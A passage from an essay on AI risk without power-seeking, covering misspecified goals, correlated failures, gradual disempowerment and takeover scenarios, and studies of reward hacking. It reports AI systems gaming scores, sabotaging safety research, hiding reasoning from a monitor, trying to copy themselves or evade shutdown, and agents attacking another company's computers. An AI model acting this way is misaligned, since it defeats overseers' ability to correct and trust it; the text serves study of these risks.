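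The most important assumption is that the AI's spending has no effect on the units people hold. Suppose the AI controls only one unit, but spending it ruins four of the people's nine, as a factory might poison farmland it doesn't own. With their remaining five units, people can at best bring the totals to three of each good, which gives a welfare of 2.20, the same as if the AI controlled nine units. If the AI's one unit ruins eight of theirs, welfare falls to zero. The limit on the harm is how much the AI can damage, which may be far more than it controls.

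### Harm that nobody can undo

Turner's example of an AI that mismanages a power grid and sets off a nuclear war is an extreme case of this. He mentions it only in passing, but the steps are not hard to imagine. The AI causes a blackout during an international crisis, which knocks out radar or communications. A government mistakes this for the start of an attack and launches its missiles. The AI controlled only the grid and never tried to control anything else. An intercontinental missile reaches its target in about half an hour, so nobody has time to trace the fault, and switching off the AI after the launch would achieve nothing.

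One reply is that the AI plays a small part in this story. Governments own the weapons, and they have allowed a situation in which a blackout, whether caused by an AI or a storm, could lead to their use. Several people would also have to misjudge what was happening, and any of them could stop the sequence. On this view, a country worried about such a war should make its warning systems more robust, which would also protect it against storms.

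That is sensible advice, but it supports only a narrower claim, that limited power means limited harm where nothing nearby can turn a small failure into a huge one. An AI with a wrong goal might also cause such failures much more often than the weather does. The coding agent imagined by Marklund and colleagues, which loosened a grid's safety thresholds to reduce recorded outages, would keep loosening them as long as its score improved.

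Laboratory work is a similar case, in which the harm spreads by itself. Suppose an AI runs experiments on viruses and its goal gives too little weight to containment. It could let a virus escape using only the equipment people gave it, and the virus would then spread regardless of how much power the AI had.

Carlsmith argues that although a bridge need not withstand a nuclear attack, a building that holds a virus capable of killing nearly everyone should, because even a small chance of release would be too high. He finds the safety record of high-security laboratories, nuclear power plants and weapons facilities far from comforting. Engineers made planes and rockets safer partly by studying crashes, but that method fails if nobody survives the first accident. He makes these points about power-seeking AI, but they apply equally to an AI that handles something dangerous without seeking power.

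### Harm that people cannot see

People can correct a problem only if they notice it, and they often look for problems in the same numbers that the AI is trying to improve. The managers of the utility company see few outages and passing tests, and they have no other way to check the grid. The agent is scored on the same results, so the harder it works to raise its score, the better the grid looks, even if the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone.

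Human approval can fail in the same way. In his talk, Carlsmith imagines training an AI by rating its behaviour out of ten. The ratings are a decent guide as long as the rater understands what the AI did. A much more capable system might get a ten by hiding what it did, by changing the rater's preferences or, in an extreme case, by forcing the rater's arm to press the button. Forcing the rater's arm is plainly an exercise of power against someone's wishes. Hiding information is harder to classify, because an AI might do it to avoid correction or because people give higher scores to work that looks good.

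An experiment that Carlsmith cites shows that a check can fail without any intention to evade it. To keep simulated organisms from replicating faster and faster, the computer scientist Charles Ofria had his program test each new mutant in isolation and delete it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop replicating there, so they passed and then multiplied quickly outside it. When Ofria randomised the test's inputs to make it harder to recognise, the organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their replication, so some still passed. This required no planning, because the test removed the fast replicators it could detect and the others had more descendants.

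One reply is that hidden harm usually comes to light. The grid will eventually fail, and then the company will find out why. People can also use checks that the AI has not learned to satisfy. In Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, Shah and colleagues recommend that separate teams build a system's safeguards and look for weaknesses in them, so that the teams are less likely to share blind spots. They also suggest that developers may want to avoid using a monitor's findings as a training signal, because the AI might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up. If the utility had sent engineers to inspect the thresholds by hand and kept their reports out of the agent's score, it would have found the problem before the blackout.

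This reply is convincing when people can recover from the eventual failure. Hidden harm is most dangerous when it builds up to something irreversible, because the first visible sign is then the catastrophe itself. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that AI systems will automate much of the research that improves them, which could also leave people very little calendar time to notice new problems and react.

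### Harm that people see and do not stop

People can notice a problem and still fail to fix it, as Carlsmith illustrates with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, the issue began to reach the highest levels of government in the late 1960s, and scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s, yet the problem is still getting worse. Carlsmith uses this history as a warning about how people might respond to early signs of power-seeking AI, but it is even more relevant to AI that does not seek power, because climate change involves no adversary resisting human efforts. People have failed to stop the harm because many different actors cause it, some of them deny it, and those who cause it do not suffer most of it.

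Carlsmith notes that harm from AI might be quicker, more direct and easier to trace to whoever caused it, which would make it easier to correct. Past responses to such harm are encouraging. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company an estimated $20 billion directly, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Nuclear accidents helped to persuade countries such as the United States to use less nuclear power, which Carlsmith suspects was an overreaction. A blackout that investigators could trace to one company's AI would probably lead to a similar response. AI systems that slowly made people less honest, or public debate less informed, might be more like climate change, because everyone would see some decline but nobody could tell which product caused it.

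### Many copies failing at once

The argument for containment is about how much power one system has. But many organisations may use copies of the same model, and the copies may all have the same fault. In terms of the earlier table, ninety systems that each control a tenth of a unit together control nine units. If they all spend everything on *a*, people's welfare is 2.20, just as if a single AI controlled the nine units. None of the ninety has sought power, and none would look dangerous alone.

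Suppose a hundred utilities each use an AI with a 1 percent chance of causing a blackout in a given year. On average, one of them will have a blackout each year, whether or not their failures are connected. If the failures are independent, the chance that all hundred utilities have a blackout in the same year is one in 10²⁰⁰. If the same conditions always trigger the same fault in every utility's AI, that chance is one in a hundred. Recovering from a blackout that hits all of them at once is much harder, because a region that has lost power usually depends on engineers and electricity from places that still have it.

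*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls this problem monoculture collapse. Agents built on the same language model can all fail on the same unusual input, and their agreement may then make the wrong answer look reliable. People often treat agreement between systems as a reason not to check, so the failure can be hidden as well as simultaneous.

Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues of twelve models on 224 programming problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A majority vote among five programs achieved less than half of the improvement in reliability that independence would have allowed. For example, if each program failed on one input in ten, a vote among five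 would fail on about 0.9 percent of inputs if failures were independent, but on more than 5 percent with less than half of that improvement.

Failures may become more correlated as models become more capable. In simulated financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that two highly capable models from different companies had more strongly correlated failures than two weak models from the same company. When the agents had misleading information, tracking error (how far something strays from what it should follow) was five to seven times as high as in a baseline with only noise. Whether models behave this way outside finance is an open question. If they do, a regulator that approved each system separately would miss this risk, so it would also need to test how the systems fail together.

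One good reply comes from *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), which finds that using a single algorithm for every decision in some area of life is less problematic than critics suppose. It cautions against relying on a quick analogy with agriculture, where planting only one crop raises the risk that the whole harvest will fail. The objections it considers mostly concern fairness and the quality of decisions, such as whether the same people would be rejected everywhere. The analogy may well be poor for those objections, but it seems much better for a hundred grid controllers with the same fault, because the danger there is that they all fail together.

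The other reply is that one fix can correct a fault that many systems share. OpenAI could undo its GPT-4o update for all users with a single rollback. A hundred utilities with different faulty systems would each need a separate repair. Copies of one model are therefore easier to correct, but more dangerous if people don't notice the fault in time.

### Which accidents would be existential

A disaster can be enormous without being existential. Carlsmith counts unintended power-seeking as high-impact if it causes more than, say, $1 trillion in total damage, and he treats the permanent disempowerment of humanity as a further step. The stock market's 2010 Flash Crash was a large failure, but its effect on share prices was temporary. According to *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, trading algorithms that used similar rules reacted together and briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in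 market value.

| Accident | What could limit it | How bad it could be |
|---|---|---|
| Similar trading agents all sell at once | Exchanges can halt trading, and prices can recover | Very large financial losses |
| One utility's grid fails | Neighbouring regions can send help | A regional disaster |
| Many grids fail together | Undamaged regions and rebuilding, if any industry still works | Very large, with many deaths, but survivors could probably rebuild |
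| A blackout sets off a nuclear war | Almost nothing after the launch | Very large, and existential if survivors could never recover |
| An engineered virus escapes from a laboratory run by an AI | Isolation, treatments and vaccines, if they come in time | Existential if the virus kills nearly everyone |

The entries in the last column are judgments, and the one about nuclear war is the most uncertain. If Turner is right that people can rebuild as long as they keep their resources and competence, even a terrible war would be an existential catastrophe only if it took those away permanently.

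The accidents that could be existential all involve something that could destroy civilisation without AI. This somewhat favours Carlsmith's view. An AI that does not seek power can cause an existential catastrophe only through dangers that people have already created and connected it to, whereas one that seeks power could look for such dangers or make new ones. People can therefore do a great deal to prevent direct harm by choosing what to connect an AI to.

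However, an AI can cause direct harm even if its goal is only slightly wrong. It could start an accidental war without the severe misalignment that Thorstad considers necessary for an AI to disempower humanity. For example, a grid controller that put slightly too much weight on avoiding recorded outages could cause a blackout that started a war, even if it cared about people in every other respect.

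### Whether such accidents need a wrong goal

An AI could cause great harm without having a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues give the example of an agent that overloads a transmission line by mistake. If this caused an outage that set off a war, the war would be just as destructive as one set off by a misaligned system.

The utility's coding agent is harder to classify. Its behaviour is misaligned under the definition Carlsmith uses, because the agent pursues a low number of recorded outages and the company wants a safe grid. But if the agent did not know that loose thresholds lead to blackouts, it caused the harm unknowingly, which is how Shah and colleagues define a mistake. Their notion of knowledge is very broad and includes an "instinctive" bias that a model has learned, so they might classify many such cases as misalignment. They also limit mistakes to short sequences of outputs, and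 an agent might loosen thresholds little by little for months. Their categories are not meant to be exhaustive, and a slow, unknowing harm caused by a wrong goal fits none of them neatly.

Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside as the lesser danger partly because human mistakes rarely cause severe harm. They admit that this is partly because they set a high bar for severe harm. Different people also tend to make different mistakes, so the same error doesn't usually occur in many places at once. Copies of one AI could make the same mistake everywhere, so the human record may be too reassuring.

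The cause of an accident matters most when people choose a remedy. Shah and colleagues list four remedies for mistakes, only some of which would also work against a wrong goal. Making the AI more capable would help the agent that did not know about the transmission line, but a more capable agent with a wrong goal might only find better ways to keep its count of outages low. A "shield" that verifies the safety of each action would stop the overload. But an agent that scored higher when its actions were approved would have a reason to look for harmful actions that the shield lets through. Staged deployment, in which developers release a system gradually, can reveal both mistakes and wrong goals if the harm appears early and where people are looking.

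Finally, they suggest not using AI in situations with extreme stakes. This limits the damage from any failure, whether the AI has the wrong goal or merely lacks a fact. It also requires people to keep AI out of the most important jobs, even when it seems to do them better than they can.

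## When people hand over the power themselves

Keeping AI out of the most important jobs works only as long as people are willing to do without it there. If an AI does a job better or more cheaply than a person, companies, armies and governments have a reason to use it, and those that hesitate may lose out to their rivals. Without seizing anything, AI systems could come to run most of what people depend on through granted power, meaning power that people knowingly hand over.

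This possibility fits awkwardly with a division into direct harm and harm through acquired power. An AI that does damage using only the power people gave it causes direct harm. But Carlsmith's argument that people could contain such harm assumes that the AI has limited power, and here people keep giving it more. If people ended up with no say over their future, the result would also look much like a takeover.

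### Getting what people can measure

In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) doubted that catastrophe would come from a malicious AI that surprised its makers and quickly overpowered everyone. The first part of his alternative starts with the difference between goals that people can measure quickly and goals that they cannot. Someone who wants to convince Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. No quick test shows whether someone has helped Bob work out if Alice would bring about the society he wants. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it widens the gap between how well people can pursue the two kinds of goal.

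Institutions then use AI to improve what they can measure. Companies use it to raise profits, and police forces to reduce complaints and make people feel safe. At first these measures track what people care about. Later, the best way to raise profits is to manipulate customers and capture regulators, and the best way to make people feel safe is to hide police failures. Investors own shares in increasingly profitable companies, but when they try to use their money to change something, their advisers trick them into believing they have succeeded.

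For a while, people notice such problems and choose better measures, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend for an incomplete proxy. Christiano expects this to fail because society becomes too complex for people to work out the fixes themselves. They hand that job over too, to systems that also learn by trial and error and pursue something easy to measure. Eventually, millions of systems, each pursuing its own simple target, together obstruct attempts at large reforms.

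In the scenario Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Many people sense a problem, but their reform movements lack a clear aim, and states that slow automation fall behind economically and militarily. Educated people disagree in good faith about whether the situation is bad, because people do get richer for a time and the trend resembles ordinary corporate lobbying. Eventually human reasoning can't compete with constantly improving manipulation, and people lose any real ability to steer society.

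Christiano is describing what he expects if researchers fail to solve intent alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what their users want. He also assumes that companies deploy AI broadly before it becomes overwhelmingly capable. If progress were very fast, he would expect something closer to the stereotype of a sudden AI takeover. In the whimper scenario, the harm therefore comes from wrong goals, and no single system has to be especially powerful. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said that the most likely risk scenarios involve a world where very few people understand the most important domains.

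### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, wrote stories in which humanity dies out without any single person or machine causing it. The main one in Critch (2021), *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, begins with software that helps managers make profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost their whole job. Companies that automate their decisions pull ahead, so the others do the same.

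The most automated companies, including robotic factories, begin trading mainly with each other and form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. One develops software that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software, and within a few years most of the web's human workers have retired on generous terms. Banks run by people are too slow, so the companies switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators with no paper trail. People enjoy plentiful cheap goods, and courts that judge companies by their effect on consumers find no harm to punish. By the time everyone is certain that the companies' objectives are bad for humanity, the companies' facilities are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies slowly use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until people can no longer survive.

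Critch then changes the details. In one version, companies automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate instead of losing their customers, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules boom and stricter ones either loosen theirs or lose importance. Each version ends the same way. Critch calls this kind of process robust and agent-agnostic, meaning that it tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front.

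Correcting or shutting down one company's AI might achieve little, because another company's AI would take its place. Critch thinks researchers should give each AI strong preferences against human extinction, and should also reduce the competitive pressure between companies because that pressure is itself a cause of the danger.

### Why the economy, culture and the state might stop needing people

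Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) extended the worry to the whole of society, calling it gradual disempowerment. They argue that people could lose their influence through incremental improvements in AI, without AI systems coordinating to take power, because machines would outcompete people in almost every role, including companionship. The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the hypothesis but sets out its three main domains clearly.

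In the economy, companies replace workers with AI, and then replace the people who decide what to buy and build. Employers have an obvious incentive to do this. But paid work gives people influence as well as income, because a company that needs workers must treat them well enough to keep them, and a strike can hurt it. Workers lose that influence when the company no longer needs them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) extends this scenario to the point where people without paid work cannot afford to survive. The protections it proposes mostly apply after deployment, such as managing how AI enters society and making sure people's needs are met.

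In culture, AI-generated material could crowd out what people make and change which ideas spread. A publisher may choose it because it is cheap, a reader because it is enjoyable, and a lonely person may prefer an AI companion because it never gets tired of them. Some of this material may succeed by exploiting people's weaknesses. These choices could together change the culture without anyone intending it.

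The state could become an efficient bureaucracy run by AI that leaves citizens no real way to take part. Officials would save time and money at each step of the handover. Governments have usually needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and administrators, which gave them a reason to listen. That reason can weaken in countries that live off oil revenue, where the government depends less on taxing its people. A government that taxed automated companies and used AI for policing might need its people even less.

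People who lose influence in one of these domains can normally use their influence in another to protect themselves. Workers who lose their jobs can vote for a government that will help them, and citizens whose government ignores them can stop work. These remedies fail if all three domains stop depending on people at about the same time. The companies that gain most from automation can also pay for lobbying, and a culture shaped by AI can influence what voters want.

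### Decisive and accumulative catastrophes

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. In a decisive risk, an abrupt, large-scale event causes human extinction or permanently reduces humanity's potential. In an accumulative risk, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where individually minor emissions add up to a major effect.

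Her main example is set in 2040. AI has filled public debate with convincing fakes, criminals use household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories design more dangerous pathogens. Governments watch their citizens closely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of pre-2025 jobs. Each problem makes the others harder to handle. The example differs from the whimper because much of the harm comes from criminals and governments using AI on purpose, so the example doesn't depend on a misspecified goal or an AI that seeks power.

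The paperclip maximizer is Kasirzadeh's standard example of a decisive catastrophe. Christiano's whimper and gradual disempowerment both build up slowly, but they don't strictly meet her definition of an accumulative catastrophe, because neither has a triggering event or an obvious collapse. The second part of Christiano's essay comes closer, since a long build-up ends in a sudden breakdown, but it involves AI systems that seek influence. The speed of a catastrophe therefore doesn't determine whether it involves power-seeking.

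| Scenario | How people lose control | Must an AI seek power? |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximizer | One AI takes control | Yes |
| Whimper | Institutions hand over decisions until nobody can steer | No |
| Production web | Competition drives out companies that wait for people | Not until people try to stop it |
| Gradual disempowerment | The economy, culture and the state stop needing people | No |
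| Perfect storm of 2040 | Smaller harms weaken society until a shock destroys it | No |
| Influence-seeking systems | They stop cooperating once people cannot recover | Yes, or they act as if they did |

### Whether these cases are about power after all

In all of these scenarios, people end up without power. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales separates the question of whether AI systems gain power from the question of whether people lose it, and asks whether the second would follow from the first. The separation is also useful because people might lose control of their future even if no AI tried to gain it.

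In the illustration with two goods, too, the harm depended on how many units the AI controlled, not on whether it took them or people handed them over.

The power test limits an AI to power that people gave it and can take back. In the whimper, people gave the systems all the power those systems have, but can no longer take it back. A defender of the claim that power is the main danger can therefore cite these scenarios, but they count against the narrower claim that power-seeking is the main danger. Removing all power-seeking from an AI would prevent a paperclip catastrophe, but not necessarily the whimper.

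Consent is also harder to judge for a whole society than for one owner. Each company that automates its management does so willingly, and may be right to, given what its competitors are doing. Yet few people would agree to a future in which companies ignored them. Whether people lose power "against people's wishes" therefore depends on whether the phrase refers to each step, which is voluntary, or to the outcome, which almost nobody would choose.

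### How influence can grow without anyone planning it

The second part of Christiano's essay is about patterns that expand their own influence, such as some organisms, corrupt bureaucracies and growth-obsessed companies. These patterns come to dominate large systems unless competitors or deliberate efforts hold them back. He worries that training will produce AI systems of this kind, because performing well in training is also a good way to gain influence.

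At first these systems would gain influence by being useful and looking harmless. Occasionally one would fail badly, perhaps an automated company that disappeared with its customers' money. People might understand the danger in general but do little without a clear warning, and if they were good at fixing small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one that would warn them. Eventually people would depend so heavily on AI that they could not recover if many systems failed together. The influence-seeking systems would then have no reason to keep cooperating. During a war or a natural disaster, a few would stop doing their jobs, which would worsen the crisis and cause others to fail. Christiano calls this "going out with a bang". Unlike an ordinary accident, it would leave people facing powerful systems they could not get rid of.

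He says the concern is the same whether the relevant reasoning happens inside one computer or across an economy of many interacting agents, so his argument doesn't depend on a single AI forming a secret plan. Competition between products could have this effect even if no product represented the concept of power.

Suppose customers use a hundred copies of an AI adviser, and one copy happens to give advice that leads its customers to consult it more often. Customers therefore order more copies like it, and the number of these copies doubles each year while the number of ordinary copies stays the same. Inspectors look for copies with the habit and delete some each year.

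| Year | Share with the habit if inspectors delete none | If they delete 40 percent a year | If they delete 60 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 24% | 2% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 91% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 20 | More than 99.9% | 28% | 0.01% |

The inspectors must find more than half of these copies every year to stop them from spreading. If the copies multiplied by only 1.1 a year, finding a little over 9 percent would be enough. Christiano similarly argues that any effort to suppress influence-seeking depends on the suppressors knowing more than the systems they are trying to catch. Inspectors who look for one obvious sign of the habit will delete the copies that show it and leave the rest, as Ofria's test did with his simulated organisms.

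None of these copies seeks power in Carlsmith's sense, because none actively tries to gain it, and a developer who searched their reasoning for a plan to do so would find nothing. But the advisers with this habit would soon influence most customers' decisions. An AI that did plan to gain influence would spread in the same way and might be better at avoiding the inspectors, so competition can favour both planned and unplanned influence.

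People might refuse to hand over the most dangerous jobs. The 2022 *Threat Model Literature Review*, by members of DeepMind's safety team, asks why governments would not regulate important infrastructure, for example by requiring that people make military decisions. It adds that the story of influence-seeking systems leaves out which systems people would automate and how these would fail, so it is hard to judge how likely the cascade is. A reader of Christiano's essay thought the scenario was worse than it sounded, arguing that if all the armies worth having were robotic, badly aligned systems would control a force that people could not overcome.

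### Whether people could take the power back

The most natural objection to the whimper scenario is that people can switch off systems that do not resist. They can take back the power they granted if they notice the problem in time, and many would have good reason to. OpenAI rolled back a sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, which shows that wide adoption does not always prevent such a reversal.

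When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users complained that they had lost something they relied on or were fond of. The company restored the model for paying users within days. GPT-4o did nothing to bring this about, and the stakes were small, but the episode shows that people may defend a system even if it has no wish to survive. In one version of the production web, people ask their governments to shut the companies down, but the governments find that this would take a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

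Dependence need not be permanent, and countries have replaced fuels, currencies and empires that once seemed indispensable, though often slowly and with great difficulty. Replacement is harder when it needs skills that people have stopped practising. Rivalry also makes it harder, because a country that pulls back loses an advantage that its rivals keep. According to Jedlička, the current US administration sees its technology companies as critical to keeping America's lead in AI and its military dominance, while the Chinese state is putting vast resources into AI research, partly for military purposes. Acting alone, neither government would find it easy to take power back from AI.

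### Owners who still want something

A second objection is that automated companies would still have shareholders, who want money to spend on things they enjoy. If each company's AI does what its owners want, it is hard to see why the companies would together destroy the air their owners breathe. An honest AI in charge of a company would explain the danger to the board and help it reach an agreement with other companies. This suggests that the production web requires misaligned systems after all, and Critch does say that the companies' true objectives are opaque networks of parameters, which training has tuned to be productive.

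The story also works with smaller misalignments. Suppose an AI chief executive meets the board regularly so the board can check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board asks for fewer of them. The AI warns that it will then make more decisions the board would dislike, and the board accepts this because its competitors have done the same. All the boards might prefer that every company slow down, but none wants to slow down alone.

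The strength of this pressure depends on how much keeping people involved would slow growth. Suppose two companies start at the same size, and one grows at 10 percent a year through full automation. If the other grows at 9 percent because it pays some of its profits to people, it still accounts for 39 percent of their combined output after fifty years. If it grows at 5 percent because it waits for human approval, its share falls to 9 percent. Companies may therefore be able to support people even under strong competition, but may not be able to let them make the decisions. People could end up rich but without influence, dependent on systems that had no particular reason to keep paying them.

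A law that made every company wait would remove the disadvantage of waiting, but it would have to cover rival countries as well. AI could help with this, since systems that served their owners faithfully would try to avoid a disaster none of their owners wanted, and they might negotiate better than people. Critics and defenders of these scenarios disagree mainly about whether such agreements would come in time.

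Another proposal is to give each person an AI of their own. Contributors to a discussion of *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* disagreed about whether corrigible AI would solve the problem. A corrigible system accepts correction and serves someone else's larger purpose rather than acting as an agent in its own right. One contributor acknowledged that corrigibility was still only a concept but thought it would address disempowerment fairly directly. Another pointed out that Kulveit and colleagues disagree, but was unsure whether they doubted that everyone would get such an AI or that having one would be enough. The first doubt is about politics and the distribution of wealth. Even with a perfectly loyal AI, someone with no job and no shares might have nothing for it to bargain with.

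### Societies that fight back

Jedlička argues that the scenarios of gradual decline described by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues leave out much of what societies do. In his view, they include feedback that makes the risks worse but none that holds them back, and they show people sliding into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and resist. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of technology to an open door, which people can choose to walk through or not.

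The criticism is a fair warning against extrapolating from present trends, but it weakens some scenarios more than others. Christiano and Critch both describe opposition and give reasons why it fails. Kasirzadeh also includes a case where citizens resist surveillance and governments respond by watching them more closely. In each scenario, resistance could slow automation or provoke something worse, and which of these happens may differ from country to country.

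Conflict does not guarantee a good result either. Jedlička gives the example of a bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. People's expectations about AI might similarly cause major disruption before any system could take control. For instance, a government that believed its rival was about to automate its army might automate its own first.

### When the systems do resist

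The classification would change if the systems themselves resisted. The companies in the production web have well-defended facilities by the time people try to stop them. If a company's AI used those defences to prevent people from shutting it down, it would be keeping power against their wishes. In Critch's fastest version, automated organisations go further by leaking information to weaken human companies, giving away cars and yachts to discourage regulation, and sending armed drones to visit national leaders. Carlsmith would readily count this as power-seeking.

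A sceptic could point out that some versions of the scenario become a catastrophe only when the systems seek power. But people can also fail to reclaim power because they cannot agree, cannot manage without the systems, or do not understand what has happened. In Christiano's "bloodless" version of the second part, a military leader gives an order and finds that the automated forces ignore it. The leader might suspect a rebellion, but forces that had learned to follow a slightly different measure of a good order would also ignore it, and the leader would have no more control over them than over rebels.

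## What experiments and incidents show about the link

Christiano's and Critch's scenarios depend on AI systems that nobody has built yet, but researchers can use existing language models to test the narrower claim that a system with a wrong goal will go on to seek power. In 2025 and 2026, they trained models to game their scores and checked whether the models misbehaved in other ways. They also measured whether capable models' errors look like the pursuit of a goal. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the computers of another company, Hugging Face, while trying to pass a test.

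### Whether gaming spreads to other misconduct

In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several language models on more than a thousand examples of harmless gaming. Each example showed a small task, such as writing a poem or a simple piece of code, with an answer that exploited the scoring method instead of doing the task well. The models then gamed new tasks and preferred graders who knew less. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, also misbehaved in ways unrelated to scoring. It fantasised about setting up a dictatorship, encouraged users to poison their husbands, and tried to evade shutdown.

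Ruling a country doesn't help a model score well on a poem, so instrumental convergence cannot explain the dictatorship. The examples may instead have taught GPT-4.1 something general about how it behaves, so that it learned other bad behaviour along with the gaming. If so, a model can have both a wrong goal and a preference for power without the goal causing the preference.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran a more realistic version in November 2025. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, its researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks from the company's real training programme. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its answers included reasoning about hiding malicious ones. When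 it worked on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time, in ways that would have made cheating harder to detect.

The sabotage looks more like power-seeking, because a model that benefits from cheating has a reason to weaken whatever would catch it. But it could also be another kind of misconduct that the model picked up along with cheating. Another Anthropic result supports this second reading. When Anthropic told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of the wider misconduct disappeared. The reward for cheating was the same in both cases, so the wider misconduct seems to have depended on what cheating implied about the model's character.

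This gives developers a way to weaken the link, but Anthropic also found that ordinary safety training on chat conversations can mislead them. The training made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted on its own. The model would have looked fixed to a developer who tested only chat, much as OpenAI's tests missed the flattery in GPT-4o.

In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, Yufei He and colleagues (2025) gave models a goal and checked their replies for instrumental goals, meaning intermediate aims that nobody had asked for. They expected to find these more often in models trained by reinforcement learning to get results, such as OpenAI's o1, than in models trained mainly on human approval, and their early results pointed that way. In one case, a model told to make money tried to copy itself.

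In tests like this one, the prompt supplies the goal and often the opportunity. A model trained on many stories about rebellious machines may simply continue the story that the prompt seems to begin, and writing a plan to copy itself is far from actually doing so. Such tests can show that a model connects a goal with gaining power, but they provide little evidence of how often it would act on that connection in ordinary use.

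### Training that rewards no multi-step plans

Acquiring power usually takes effort now and brings benefits later. A thief, for example, gains nothing from a stolen password until using it. Developers might therefore remove much of the incentive to acquire power by training a system so that later rewards never reinforce earlier steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested such a method in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper.

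Reward hacking can be single-step or multi-step. In a single-step hack, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot tells a user what they want to hear. A multi-step hack needs at least two steps that earn the reward only together. For example, an agent might tamper with whatever measures its work and then exploit the tampering. Multi-step hacks are harder to catch because early steps can ruin the evaluation of later ones.

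Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action according to everything that follows from it. MONA, a method from Farquhar and colleagues, uses only the action's immediate reward and an overseer's opinion of how useful the action will be later. The overseer forms that opinion without seeing the action's results. The agent can still learn actions whose benefits come later, but only when the overseer expects those benefits.

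One test of MONA used a simple grid world in which an agent moved blocks while a camera watched. The designers wanted the agent to score with one block, but it could score twice if it first blocked the camera. Suppose that each score is worth 1 and that a reward one step later counts 0.9 times as much. Scoring at once is worth 1. Blocking the camera earns nothing now but allows scores on the next two steps, worth 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, so ordinary training favours blocking the camera. Under MONA, the agent would get only whatever approval the overseer gave for blocking the camera. An overseer who saw no point in it would give none, so the agent would do better to score.

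The other two settings used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the agent wrote tests and then the code that had to pass them. Under ordinary training it learned to write correct but trivial tests, so its measured reward was high while its code did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA agent had a lower measured reward but did much better on the separate tests. In the other setting, an agent decided on loan applications. The applicant's nationality predicted whether the loan would perform well, and a monitor checked the agent's notes for mentions of it. Ordinary training taught the agent to record nationality in a hidden form that the monitor missed. MONA prevented these hacks too, without making the overseer any better at detecting them.

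Farquhar and colleagues also prove that an ordinary agent choosing an action has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state and the two rewards it is about to receive. This is a precise version of the difference between seeking power and merely gaming a score. If later rewards don't count in an agent's training, it isn't rewarded for gathering resources it could use later.

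MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. A chatbot that flatters its users will keep flattering them, and an agent still has a reason to mislead the person who approves its actions. So even if the method worked perfectly, a system could do direct harm by pursuing a bad proxy. MONA also does not guarantee that an agent has no long-term plans. Farquhar and colleagues note that if developers succeed in giving a model a character, the model might pursue hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. This concern is serious because the misconduct in Anthropic's results went well beyond what the rewards encouraged.

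MONA might also reduce performance. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players, and an overseer who judged moves in advance would not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems available when they wrote, because the risks from those systems were limited, and presented it as preparation for far more capable ones. All three settings were small and built to produce the hacks, so the results show that MONA can remove an incentive the researchers created on purpose, but not how often commercial training creates one.

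### Whether errors look like goals or accidents

The arguments about power-seeking assume a system that keeps pursuing the same goal over many steps. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or fail at random. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into bias, which comes from its average behaviour being wrong, and variance, which comes from its behaviour differing between attempts. They call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 when the model always fails in the same way and 1 when its failures have no consistent direction.

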